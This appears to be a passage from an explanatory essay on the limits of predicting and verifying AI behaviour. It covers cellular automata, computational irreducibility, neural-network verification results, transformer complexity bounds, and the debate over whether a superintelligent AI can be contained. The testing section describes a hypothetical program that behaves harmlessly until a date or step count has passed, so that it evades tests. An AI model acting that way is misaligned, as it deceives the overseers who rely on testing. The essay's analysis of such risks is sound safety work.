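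Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Suppose the row starts with a single black cell. After t steps, the cell x places to the right of the start is black if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- t + x is even.
- Written in binary, (t + x)/2 has a 1 only in places where t also has a 1.

After 1,048,576 steps, for instance, t is a 1 followed by twenty zeros in binary. Within the reach of the pattern, only 0 and t meet the second condition, so the row has exactly two black cells, each 1,048,576 places from the start. Running the rule that far would take more than a trillion cell updates. Natal and Al-saadi (2024) note in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* that the work needed to find one cell of Rule 90 grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

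### Rule 30

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes black if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour is black; the cell or its right neighbour (or both) is black. From a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks random over much of its width. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the column starting at that cell begins 1101110011.

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Stephen Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes an amount of work at least proportional to n. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates to find the nth cell. Very close to half of the first billion cells (500,025,038) are black. Wolfram tried statistical tests and neural networks on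 the column and found no regularity that would help predict it.

Researchers have since found partial results, but no shortcut to the centre column. Natal and Al-saadi merge several steps of a rule into one larger rule and store its results in a table. This reduces the time for computing the nth row of any one-dimensional automaton from about n² to n²/log n, which is a small saving. They estimate that a table for 27 steps at a time would fill 4.5 petabytes, and that the method would take about 60 years to overtake a well-written direct program.

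Some parts of the pattern have shortcuts. Cells at a fixed distance from its right-hand edge follow a repeating sequence, and *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Nersissian, 2026) derives limits on how long the repeating part can be. This doesn't help with the centre column, because the edge moves one cell further away from it at every step.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) describes new ways to represent Rule 30 and states that they leave Wolfram's questions unanswered, but it rules out some very simple shortcuts. Any finite automaton that reads the binary digits of n from right to left and returns the colour of the nth cell must have at least 8,191 states. Under Rule 150, by contrast, a few states are enough for the column beside the centre, because the colour depends only on whether n in binary ends in an even or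 odd number of zeros.

People have nevertheless proved facts about Rule 30 that hold at every future step. Wolfram describes a proof from 1986 by the mathematician Erica Jen that no two columns can both become periodic. For neighbouring columns, it goes as follows:

1. The rule also works sideways. If we know a cell's new colour, its old colour and the old colour of its right neighbour, we can work out the old colour of its left neighbour. Two neighbouring columns therefore determine the next column to the left, and so on.
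2. Suppose that from step s onwards both columns repeat every p steps. Then every column to their left also repeats every p steps from step s onwards.
3. A column d places to the left of the starting cell is white until step d, when the edge of the pattern arrives and turns it black.
4. If d is at least s + p, that column is white for a whole period after step s. It should then stay white forever, but it turns black at step d.

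The proof takes a few lines and does not determine the colour of the millionth cell in the centre column. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) similarly proves that the centre column cannot stay white forever if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. Under Rule 90, the column does stay white forever if the starting row has just one black cell on each side of the centre.

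### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram has argued since the early 1980s that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can determine their behaviour with significantly less work than running them. He strongly suspects that Rule 30 is one of them, but has no proof.

Computational irreducibility is hard to define precisely. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) considers the simplest definition, that the only way to find step n is to go through all the earlier steps. Under that definition, a method that went through n − 1 slightly different steps would count as a shortcut, although it saves no work. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, propose a definition that doesn't count such near-copies as shortcuts. They prove that if a system is irreducible in their sense, no computation of its nth state is faster than simulation.

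Proving that a particular system is irreducible is much harder, because it means ruling out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. Until the 1990s, for example, people assumed that finding the nth digit of π required all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to calculate a distant binary digit without them, although the work still grows at least in proportion to n. Wolfram acknowledges that most known lower bounds on computing time are weak.

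Mathematicians have proved that no large shortcut exists for some artificial programs, such as Reverse, but they only suspect it for some simple ones, such as Rule 30. Neither case shows that an AI system's behaviour is irreducible. But a developer who knows of no shortcut is in much the same position as if none existed, and has to run the system to see what it outputs.

### Predicting coarse features

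A system with unpredictable details can still have predictable large-scale features. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room. Nobody can track every molecule, but a simple law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. On this view, calling a system irreducible may only mean that nobody has found the right variables to describe it.

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested the idea on all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single cell, which discards some of the information. They then looked for a coarse rule to run on the new row. Replacing the blocks and running the coarse rule for one step must always give the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then replacing the blocks.

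Rule 146 looks random, but it has a simple coarse version. If its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. Every black region therefore loses one cell at each end per step until it is gone. In Rule 146 itself, a solid black stretch of 600 cells disappears after exactly 300 steps, however irregular its surroundings are. Rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic, has a coarse version that tracks jams, free-flowing traffic and empty road.

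Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-reversed forms. The researchers suspected that they had failed only because they lacked computing power. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) introduced a faster search and examined every block size up to seven. It found 56 new pairs of an original and a coarse rule, but none for those 16, and whether any exists remained open.

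The count of 240 overstates how much people can predict, because some of the coarse versions are nearly empty. Rule 110 is universal, so some questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to Rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step and stays white. They counted a block of five cells as black only if it contains a pattern that Rule 110 can never produce, such as white, black, white, black, white. They call this result trivial, and as a forecast it is, but "this pattern never appears after the start" has exactly the form of a safety property. Such a guarantee can matter a great deal if the pattern stands for something dangerous.

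Whether coarse prediction helps with AI depends on what people need to rule out. Total electricity use or average reply length might follow a simple law even if nobody can predict individual words. But predicting an average doesn't rule out a single wrong command, which can be enough to open a valve.

### Predicting a stronger player

An outcome can be easier to predict than the actions that lead to it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it did by making them yourself. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't predict its moves without a computer's help. They could still expect it to win, because they knew that it chose moves in order to win and was good at finding them.

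Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Before each turn, you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are then identical for the two programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. This is because a move you thought unlikely is probably stronger than you realized if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

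The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. When a friend drives a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city, the visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will end up at the airport.

The expectation that Deep Blue will win depends on the program's goal and skill. It is much weaker than a guarantee, and Deep Blue did lose some games. Its programmers could be certain that it would make only legal moves if they had proved that its move-listing code follows the rules of chess. That proof would apply equally to a far stronger player. If an AI's goal is unknown, its great skill doesn't make the outcome easier to predict or give any reason to expect a good one.

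Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the limit on predicting moves only to people without machine aid. Someone with Deep Blue's code, the position and enough computing power can find its next move by running the program. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple games. An adult who knows the best strategy for noughts and crosses can't be surprised by a cleverer move, because no cleverer move exists.

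### What the code can guarantee

CSER claims only that people can "predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code". This is compatible with what the diagonal arguments establish about forecasting complete outputs. The practical question is which consequences people can guarantee in advance.

| Aspect of behaviour | What makes a guarantee from the code possible | When people have to run the program |
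|---|---|---|
| It never takes a specified action | An invariant, or a verified filter on every action | When they have neither; each safe run then covers one input |
| Every output has a permitted form, such as a legal move | Verified code that builds or checks each output | Rarely |
| It stops | A quantity that keeps falling, or a step limit | When they have neither; a run settles the question only if it ends |
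| It stops within t steps | A known maximum for every loop | When the number of passes depends on results along the way |
| It has no run-time errors | A sound analyser that raises no alarms | To investigate the alarms that remain |
| It follows a large-scale pattern | A proven coarse rule | When nobody has found such a rule |
| It gives a particular output for a known input | A formula or another shortcut | Usually |
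| It takes a particular series of actions in changing surroundings | A very simple program and a complete list of its future inputs | Usually, with the same inputs |
| It succeeds at an open-ended task | An exact definition of success and a proof that covers every case | Usually, on a sample of tasks |
| It fails at a certain rate | Known probabilities for all inputs and a program simple enough to analyse | Usually, on a sample of inputs |

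The guarantees near the top rule out some of a program's possible behaviors but don't determine which of the rest will occur. For example, the pump controller's invariant limits tomorrow's total, but it isn't enough to predict that total.

Showing that a system will never produce a specific forbidden outcome is less than the word "predictable" suggests, but it is often what safety requires. When nobody can state the forbidden outcome as a precise rule, developers may want to know everything the system will do, so that people can judge whether it is acceptable. Running the system is usually the only practical way to find that out.

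### What testing can establish

Testing means executing the system on a sample of inputs. It doesn't require a formal specification, because people can look at each result and decide whether it is harmful. If the inputs are a random sample of those the system will receive in use, testing also gives a numerical limit on how often the system fails.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, this is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. A system with a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000 would therefore pass all 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say that 3,000 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

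As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n. Three hundred trials give a bound of about 1 in 100, and a bound of 1 in a million takes about three million trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can be far too high, since a service that handles ten million requests a day would fail ten thousand times a day. For a neural network, researchers can also try to estimate the rate from the network's internal numbers.

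The calculation is valid only if deployment resembles the trials. A pump that passed 3,000 tests with requests from nurses might still fail on a negative request from a broken keypad if none of the tests included one. The bound also doesn't cover inputs an attacker chooses. If developers retrain the system, the earlier trials tested a different program.

The system may also behave differently because the test is over. A program that checks the date and does nothing harmful before 1 January will pass any number of tests in December. Franco and Gershenson describe a version of this problem that doesn't depend on the date. For any dangerous program and any number s, someone can write a copy that wastes s steps and then behaves exactly like the original. A tester who stops each run after s steps will never see the harm, but a sound verifier that reads the code will not approve the copy.

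## How far proofs reach into neural networks

A neural network's code is short and consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Reading it reveals little about what the network does, because that depends on the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. Verification research usually uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

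A trained network with a fixed input size always halts and has finitely many possible inputs, so any exact question about its outputs is decidable. The obstacles are the amount of computation needed to find the answer and the difficulty of stating the question exactly.

The second obstacle, defining what to prove, often arises before the first. To prove that an image classifier is correct, someone would have to define exactly which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could do this would probably not need the network. Other properties can be defined exactly, such as that small changes to an image never change its label, or that sensitive information about applicants never affects a network's loan decisions.

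### Splitting a network into cases

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The specification is that the output never exceeds 1. Intervals are too crude to prove this. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, and adding the two ranges gives 0 to 2. This calculation doesn't take into account that the two differences can't both be positive.

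Splitting the inputs into two cases proves the specification:

- **x₁ ≥ x₂:** the first ReLU gives x₁ − x₂ and the second gives 0, so the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- **x₁ < x₂:** the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and returns 0. Once a verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find its largest value. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, a number with 91 digits for 300 neurons.

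Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. If z = x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) is at most (1 − z)/2. The z terms cancel when these bounds are added, so ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is at most 1. The most successful current verifiers calculate linear bounds like these and split neurons into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

Bollig gives an example of a network whose purpose is hard to guess from its weights:

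```
h1 = ReLU( 0.33x + 0.2y)
h2 = ReLU(-0.1x  + 1.13y)
h3 = ReLU( 1.03x - 1.03y)
output = 0.24*h1 + 0.84*h2 + 0.97*h3 + 0.07
```

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), the network returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. It seems to return roughly the larger input. Suppose the specification is that for inputs between 0 and 100, the output is within 1 of the larger input.

Three neurons have eight combinations of on and off states, but only three combinations can occur here. The first neuron is never off, because neither input is negative. The second is off only if x is more than 11.3 times y, and then the third must be on.

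| Inputs | Output | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ x | 0.9972y − 0.0048x + 0.07 | 0.69 |
| x from y to 11.3y | 0.9943x − 0.0019y + 0.07 | 0.69 |
| x above 11.3y | 1.0783x − 0.9511y + 0.07 | 7.9 |

The network breaks the specification in the last case, where it returns 107.9 for (100, 0). None of the three test inputs came from that region, so testing did not reveal the problem.

### Why the worst case is hard

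In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given linear specification. Checking a proposed violation takes only one run of the network, but finding a violation can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of a list of clauses, each naming three statements, and asks whether the variables can be made true or false so that every clause contains at least one true statement. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes this for each clause:

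1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

Each clause gives a result of 1 if at least one of its three statements is true, and 0 if all are false. The network adds up these results, and with n clauses, the total reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly. Extra neurons ensure that inputs between 0 and 1 count only if they are very close to 0 or 1.

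*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired the part of the proof that deals with those in-between values. It also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer, so making a network shallow doesn't guarantee an easy proof. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proved that the problem is no harder than NP for any piecewise-linear activation function. Practical verifiers depend on the fact that training a network to fly a drone, for example, is unlikely to produce an encoded logic puzzle.

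### The first proofs about a collision avoidance system

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An early design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the distance and angles between two aircraft and their speeds, and its five outputs score the possible advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

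The engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations covers every encounter. Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, also called Reluplex, and tried to prove ten properties of the networks. These are some of the results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
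| If it is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Time ran out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

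The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the specification was too strict.

Reluplex examined far fewer than 2^300 cases because, after it had fixed the states of about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined the rest. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, for example with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. However, Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

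### What verifiers can do in 2026

The same ACAS Xu problems are now routine. They are one of the benchmarks in the annual competition for these tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In July 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and many of the problems took a few seconds.

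The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the specification in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results varied a good deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What the specification requires | Settled by the winner |
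|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in specified encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted power flows and voltages stay close to the grid's limits | 68 of 69 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label survives a small change to every pixel | 177 of 200 |
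| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network, partly because some of its specifications allow changes to only a few pixels. The winner failed on over a third of the problems for the vision transformers, which are more than a thousand times smaller.

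The proposers chose problems that current tools had some chance of solving within the time limit, and often removed those that were too easy, so the 94% figure doesn't estimate what share of all networks people can verify. The winner solved 63% of the problems in a benchmark designed to be difficult, which used image classifiers trained to make proofs easier.

AI also helps write the verifiers. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

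It is less clear how far to trust the answers. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check because tools don't yet have to supply a certificate. They count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool claimed proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, although it came tenth overall. We can't tell from the scores whether that was a breakthrough or a bug. One of the organisers' longer-term goals is to make verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check.

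Rounding is still a problem too, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs with rounded ones. An output very close to a limit can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the software that runs the network.

### What a robustness proof assures

Most of the competition's image problems concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, with radius δ, if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. For an image, this means every pixel can change at once, each by up to δ. A proof covers all these changes, including any an attacker could find. Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of an ACAS Xu network at five inputs. For one of them, the advice was stable for changes of up to 0.025 but not up to 0.05.

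A proof of robustness doesn't show that a network is correct, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen image, such as a photograph of a dog. Another photograph of the same dog, or the original with a shadow across it, will usually lie far outside that neighbourhood.

Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has also proved robustness. One of the competition's classifiers sorts small images into ten categories and labels 83.5% of them correctly. If every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its full range, its certified accuracy is 66.0%. A similar network trained to withstand larger changes, up to 8/255, is much less accurate. It labels 57.2% of images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 35.5%.

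Small changes are harder to define for text than for images. The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, uses questions to chatbots, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. Its designers generated variants of each question with the same meaning, used a language model to turn every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contained each question's variants. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in a box the same label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

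A counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence produces, and a new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box that the proof covers. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger model that produced the numbers.

Proofs are more useful in a narrow system like ACAS Xu. It has only five inputs, all physical quantities, so engineers can specify a whole region of encounters instead of just the inputs close to a few examples. But those proofs cover only one piece of advice at a time, and don't establish that an aircraft that follows the advice for a minute will avoid a collision.

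### Proofs about a controller in motion

To prove something about a whole flight, a verifier must account for how each action changes the next input. One of the competition's benchmarks requires this for a neural network that steers a simulated four-rotor drone in a vertical plane. Six numbers describe the drone's state.

Like the proof that a loop stops, the method relies on a quantity that keeps falling. This quantity is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state, a little like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If V falls at every step from every starting state in a certain region, the drone moves towards its target and stays near it. A proof about one step from every state covers whole flights, so nobody has to simulate them.

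The researchers trained the controller and V together. They also trained a small network to approximate the drone's physics, so a ReLU verifier can handle the entire step from one state to the next. Each problem covers all the states in a ring around the target, where V lies between two given values. The two leading tools settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any of them.

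Another benchmark, cersyve, applies invariants to control tasks. A network defines a set of states, and the verifier must prove that every state in the set obeys the safety rule and that the controller never moves the system from a state in the set to one outside it. The proof of the drug pump's limit used the same two steps, but here training produced the invariant. Three tools settled all 12 problems, half with proofs and half with counterexamples.

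This is good evidence that people can prove lasting safety properties of learned controllers, but the systems are tiny. The drone benchmark's network has 275 parameters, and the control tasks in cersyve have two to six state variables. The drone proof also relies on the network that imitates the physics, so it applies to a real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

### Transformers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, and its attention mechanism lets each position draw information from other positions. Theorists ask whether any input can make a given transformer produce a certain output, which is a safety question when that output is forbidden.

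Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified model with unique hard attention, in which each position draws on only one other position, the one with the highest score. Real language models usually take a weighted average over many positions. The paper proves that the question is EXPSPACE-complete for the simplified model, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. On standard assumptions, any general method needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

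The proof uses a small transformer to check the record of a very long computation. In a simple case, the input is a row of 16 cells numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, each containing a symbol. Attention lets the transformer compare neighbouring cells, so it can reject any row whose numbers are out of order or whose neighbouring symbols break a rule. With N binary digits instead of four, a transformer whose size grows only modestly with N can check a row of 2^N cells, enough to represent the tape of a Turing machine with a great deal of memory. The transformer accepts only correct records of the machine's run, and the shortest such record can be doubly exponentially long.

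Other assumptions about the transformer give other results. In 2025 Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied transformer encoders, which read a whole input and return a single answer. They found the question undecidable for some encoders that calculate with unlimited precision. Fixed precision makes it decidable, but some versions are still NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

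| Model | Input length | Does any input produce a given output? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Fixed | NP-complete |
| Transformer with unique hard attention | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer encoder with fixed precision | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXP-hard in some versions |
| Some transformer encoders with unlimited precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Transformer with fixed precision and a maximum input length | Limited | Decidable, NP-hard |

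Each of these transformers halts on every input, but the question can still be undecidable because there are infinitely many inputs. The same is true of the ordinary programs that always stop but might enter a fail state.

Großmann cites the EXPSPACE result as one of the computational limits on verifying alignment. The result is weak evidence about a language model in use, because such a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and the hardest cases in the proof depend on inputs that soon outgrow any such window. For comparison, 2^(2^5) is about 4.3 billion, and 2^(2^6) is about 18 billion billion. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts that the undecidability result doesn't cover language models with a fixed context and finite precision, and applies only NP-hardness to them.

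Like other worst-case results, these don't rule out a short proof about one particular model. But the best verifier in the competition failed on many vision transformers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Someone would also have to define the forbidden outputs exactly, which nobody has done for most kinds of harm.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

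General verifiers treat a network as arithmetic, but people who know how the network solves its task may be able to find a much shorter proof. For example, once someone notices that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is the distance between x₁ and x₂, it is obvious that the output of a network computing it can't exceed 1.

Mechanistic interpretability means examining a network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used it to prove minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this becomes infeasible for longer lists.

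A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the model works. Attention concentrates on the larger numbers, and the rest of the model copies to the output whichever number receives the most attention. The researchers can therefore check how strongly the model prefers each number to smaller ones, and how reliably it copies each number, without going through every list. They tried 102 proof strategies of this kind. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but proofs based on a more faithful account of the mechanism guaranteed a higher one.

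The main obstacle was noise. A trained weight matrix contains a clear pattern plus many small deviations with no apparent purpose. In practice these deviations largely cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that their harmful effects all add up instead. These allowances accumulate across the model until the guarantee becomes worthless. Larger models have more parts, so the problem is likely to get worse with size.

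In a follow-up, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs took about a third of the time needed to check every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The time saving was real but small, and it required detailed study of a task that mathematicians already understood completely.

These proofs also concern average accuracy, so they don't rule out a failure on any particular input.

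### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has a less demanding aim. It looks for ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights using less computation than running it on random inputs. Such an estimate doesn't have to be a proof, so ARC can assume that small deviations cancel out unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

The two-neuron network can illustrate both the appeal and the danger. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Their difference then has mean 0 and variance 1/6. If we treat it as normally distributed, its average size is

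√(2/π) × √(1/6) ≈ 0.326.

The true average is 1/3. The estimate is off by less than 0.008 without running the network, while sampling would need nearly a thousand random inputs to achieve a typical error that small. But the same assumption implies that the output exceeds 1 for about 1.4% of inputs, when it never does. Safety usually depends on the extremes, where an approximation that works well for averages can be badly wrong.

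In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested two types of method on small transformers, for outputs with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One type fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to the rare output. The other searched for inputs that produce the output, then corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. Both did better than plain sampling, and searching for inputs did best. A network made by an adversary may hide behaviour that no efficient inspection can find.

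For wide networks with random weights, ARC's researchers have since developed estimates that need less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. These estimates are made by passing an approximate description of the possible values from layer to layer, much as the example above does for a single difference. Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, so these results may not apply to them.

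Progress on trained networks has been slow. In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. The largest one that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they could not fully explain how a 432-parameter network works that was trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten.

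## Whether a general AI must run arbitrary programs

Proofs about large neural networks are still infeasible, so guarantees about an AI built on one will have to come mostly from the ordinary software that turns its outputs into actions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume (Assumption 2) that a superintelligent AI could run any program and would have at least one operation that harms people. If they are right, that software can't provide guarantees either. CSER rejects the assumption, and this is the two sides' sharpest disagreement.

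### Why the assumption is plausible

The assumption is partly true by definition, because Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine in their glossary as one whose program can simulate a universal machine. An AI without this ability would fall outside their theorem, however capable it was. But they expect people to build universal machines to tackle society's hardest problems.

AI agents are already moving in this direction. As Melo and colleagues point out, an agent calls a language model in an open-ended loop, so it is no longer guaranteed to halt, and the most autonomous agents also write and run their own code. Some reasoning methods lengthen the loop on purpose. When the model outputs an end marker, the surrounding software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

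Suppose someone tells an agent to run a script and email a firm's customers when the script finishes. The agent has the same structure as HaltHarm, since it runs an arbitrary program and acts if that program stops. No algorithm can tell, for every script, whether the agent will send the emails.

Strictly speaking, though, no practical task requires a universal machine. An interpreter that cuts off every program after 10^30 steps isn't universal, yet a computer that performed a billion steps per second would take about 32 trillion years to reach the limit. In practice, an AI with this interpreter could do anything that a universal one could. Assumption 2 is false of such an AI, but the AI is hardly easier to verify, because the step limit only replaces an undecidable question with a decidable one that would take far too long to answer. Its designers would have to restrict it in a way that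 helps more with verification.

### Choosing which programs to run

CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, and CSER doubts a system that kept running arbitrary programs would count as superintelligent. A capable AI would presumably pick routines that are likely to finish and to help with its task.

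CSER also uses Turing's remark about paper, pencil and rubber to argue against Alfonseca and colleagues. A person with these tools can carry out any program, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the calculations they do.

The analogy shows that a system able to run any program need not behave randomly, but it gives much less support to a guarantee about how the system will behave. An accountant could work through the Antihydra's sequence by hand, and an employer can be confident this won't happen only because nobody is likely to ask for it. Turing was describing a person "subject to strict discipline", who follows any instructions given. An agent that runs code for its users is in the same position, and a hostile user can give it the hardest case.

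An AI that never ran new code would avoid the problem but lose much of what makes agents useful. Designers can instead let the AI run any program and restrict what those programs can do.

### An interpreter with no network instruction

Consider an interpreter that runs any program y written in a small language:

```
repeat:
    fetch the next instruction of y
    ADD, SUBTRACT:  calculate with numbers in y's memory
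    READ, WRITE:    use a memory cell, if it belongs to y
    JUMP:           go to another instruction if a number is 0
    PRINT:          add a symbol to the output
    anything else:  stop
```

With unlimited memory, this interpreter is universal, because arithmetic, memory and jumps are enough to express any computation. It also has a simple invariant:

> The interpreter's own code is unchanged, and it has never opened a network connection.

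The statement is true at the start. Calculations and writes change only y's memory, a jump changes only which instruction comes next, and PRINT changes only the output. The statement therefore stays true after every step, whatever y is and whether or not y ever stops.

The part about the interpreter's code is essential. If WRITE did not check who owned a cell, y could overwrite the interpreter and add a network instruction to it. The attempted proof would then fail at WRITE, exposing the mistake.

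It is undecidable whether y ever prints the digit 7. But no program in this language can open a connection, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to whether y ever opens one, and the answer is always no. Universality concerns what a machine can compute, while its possible effects on the world depend on which other operations it has. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore need the separate premise that one of those operations is harmful.

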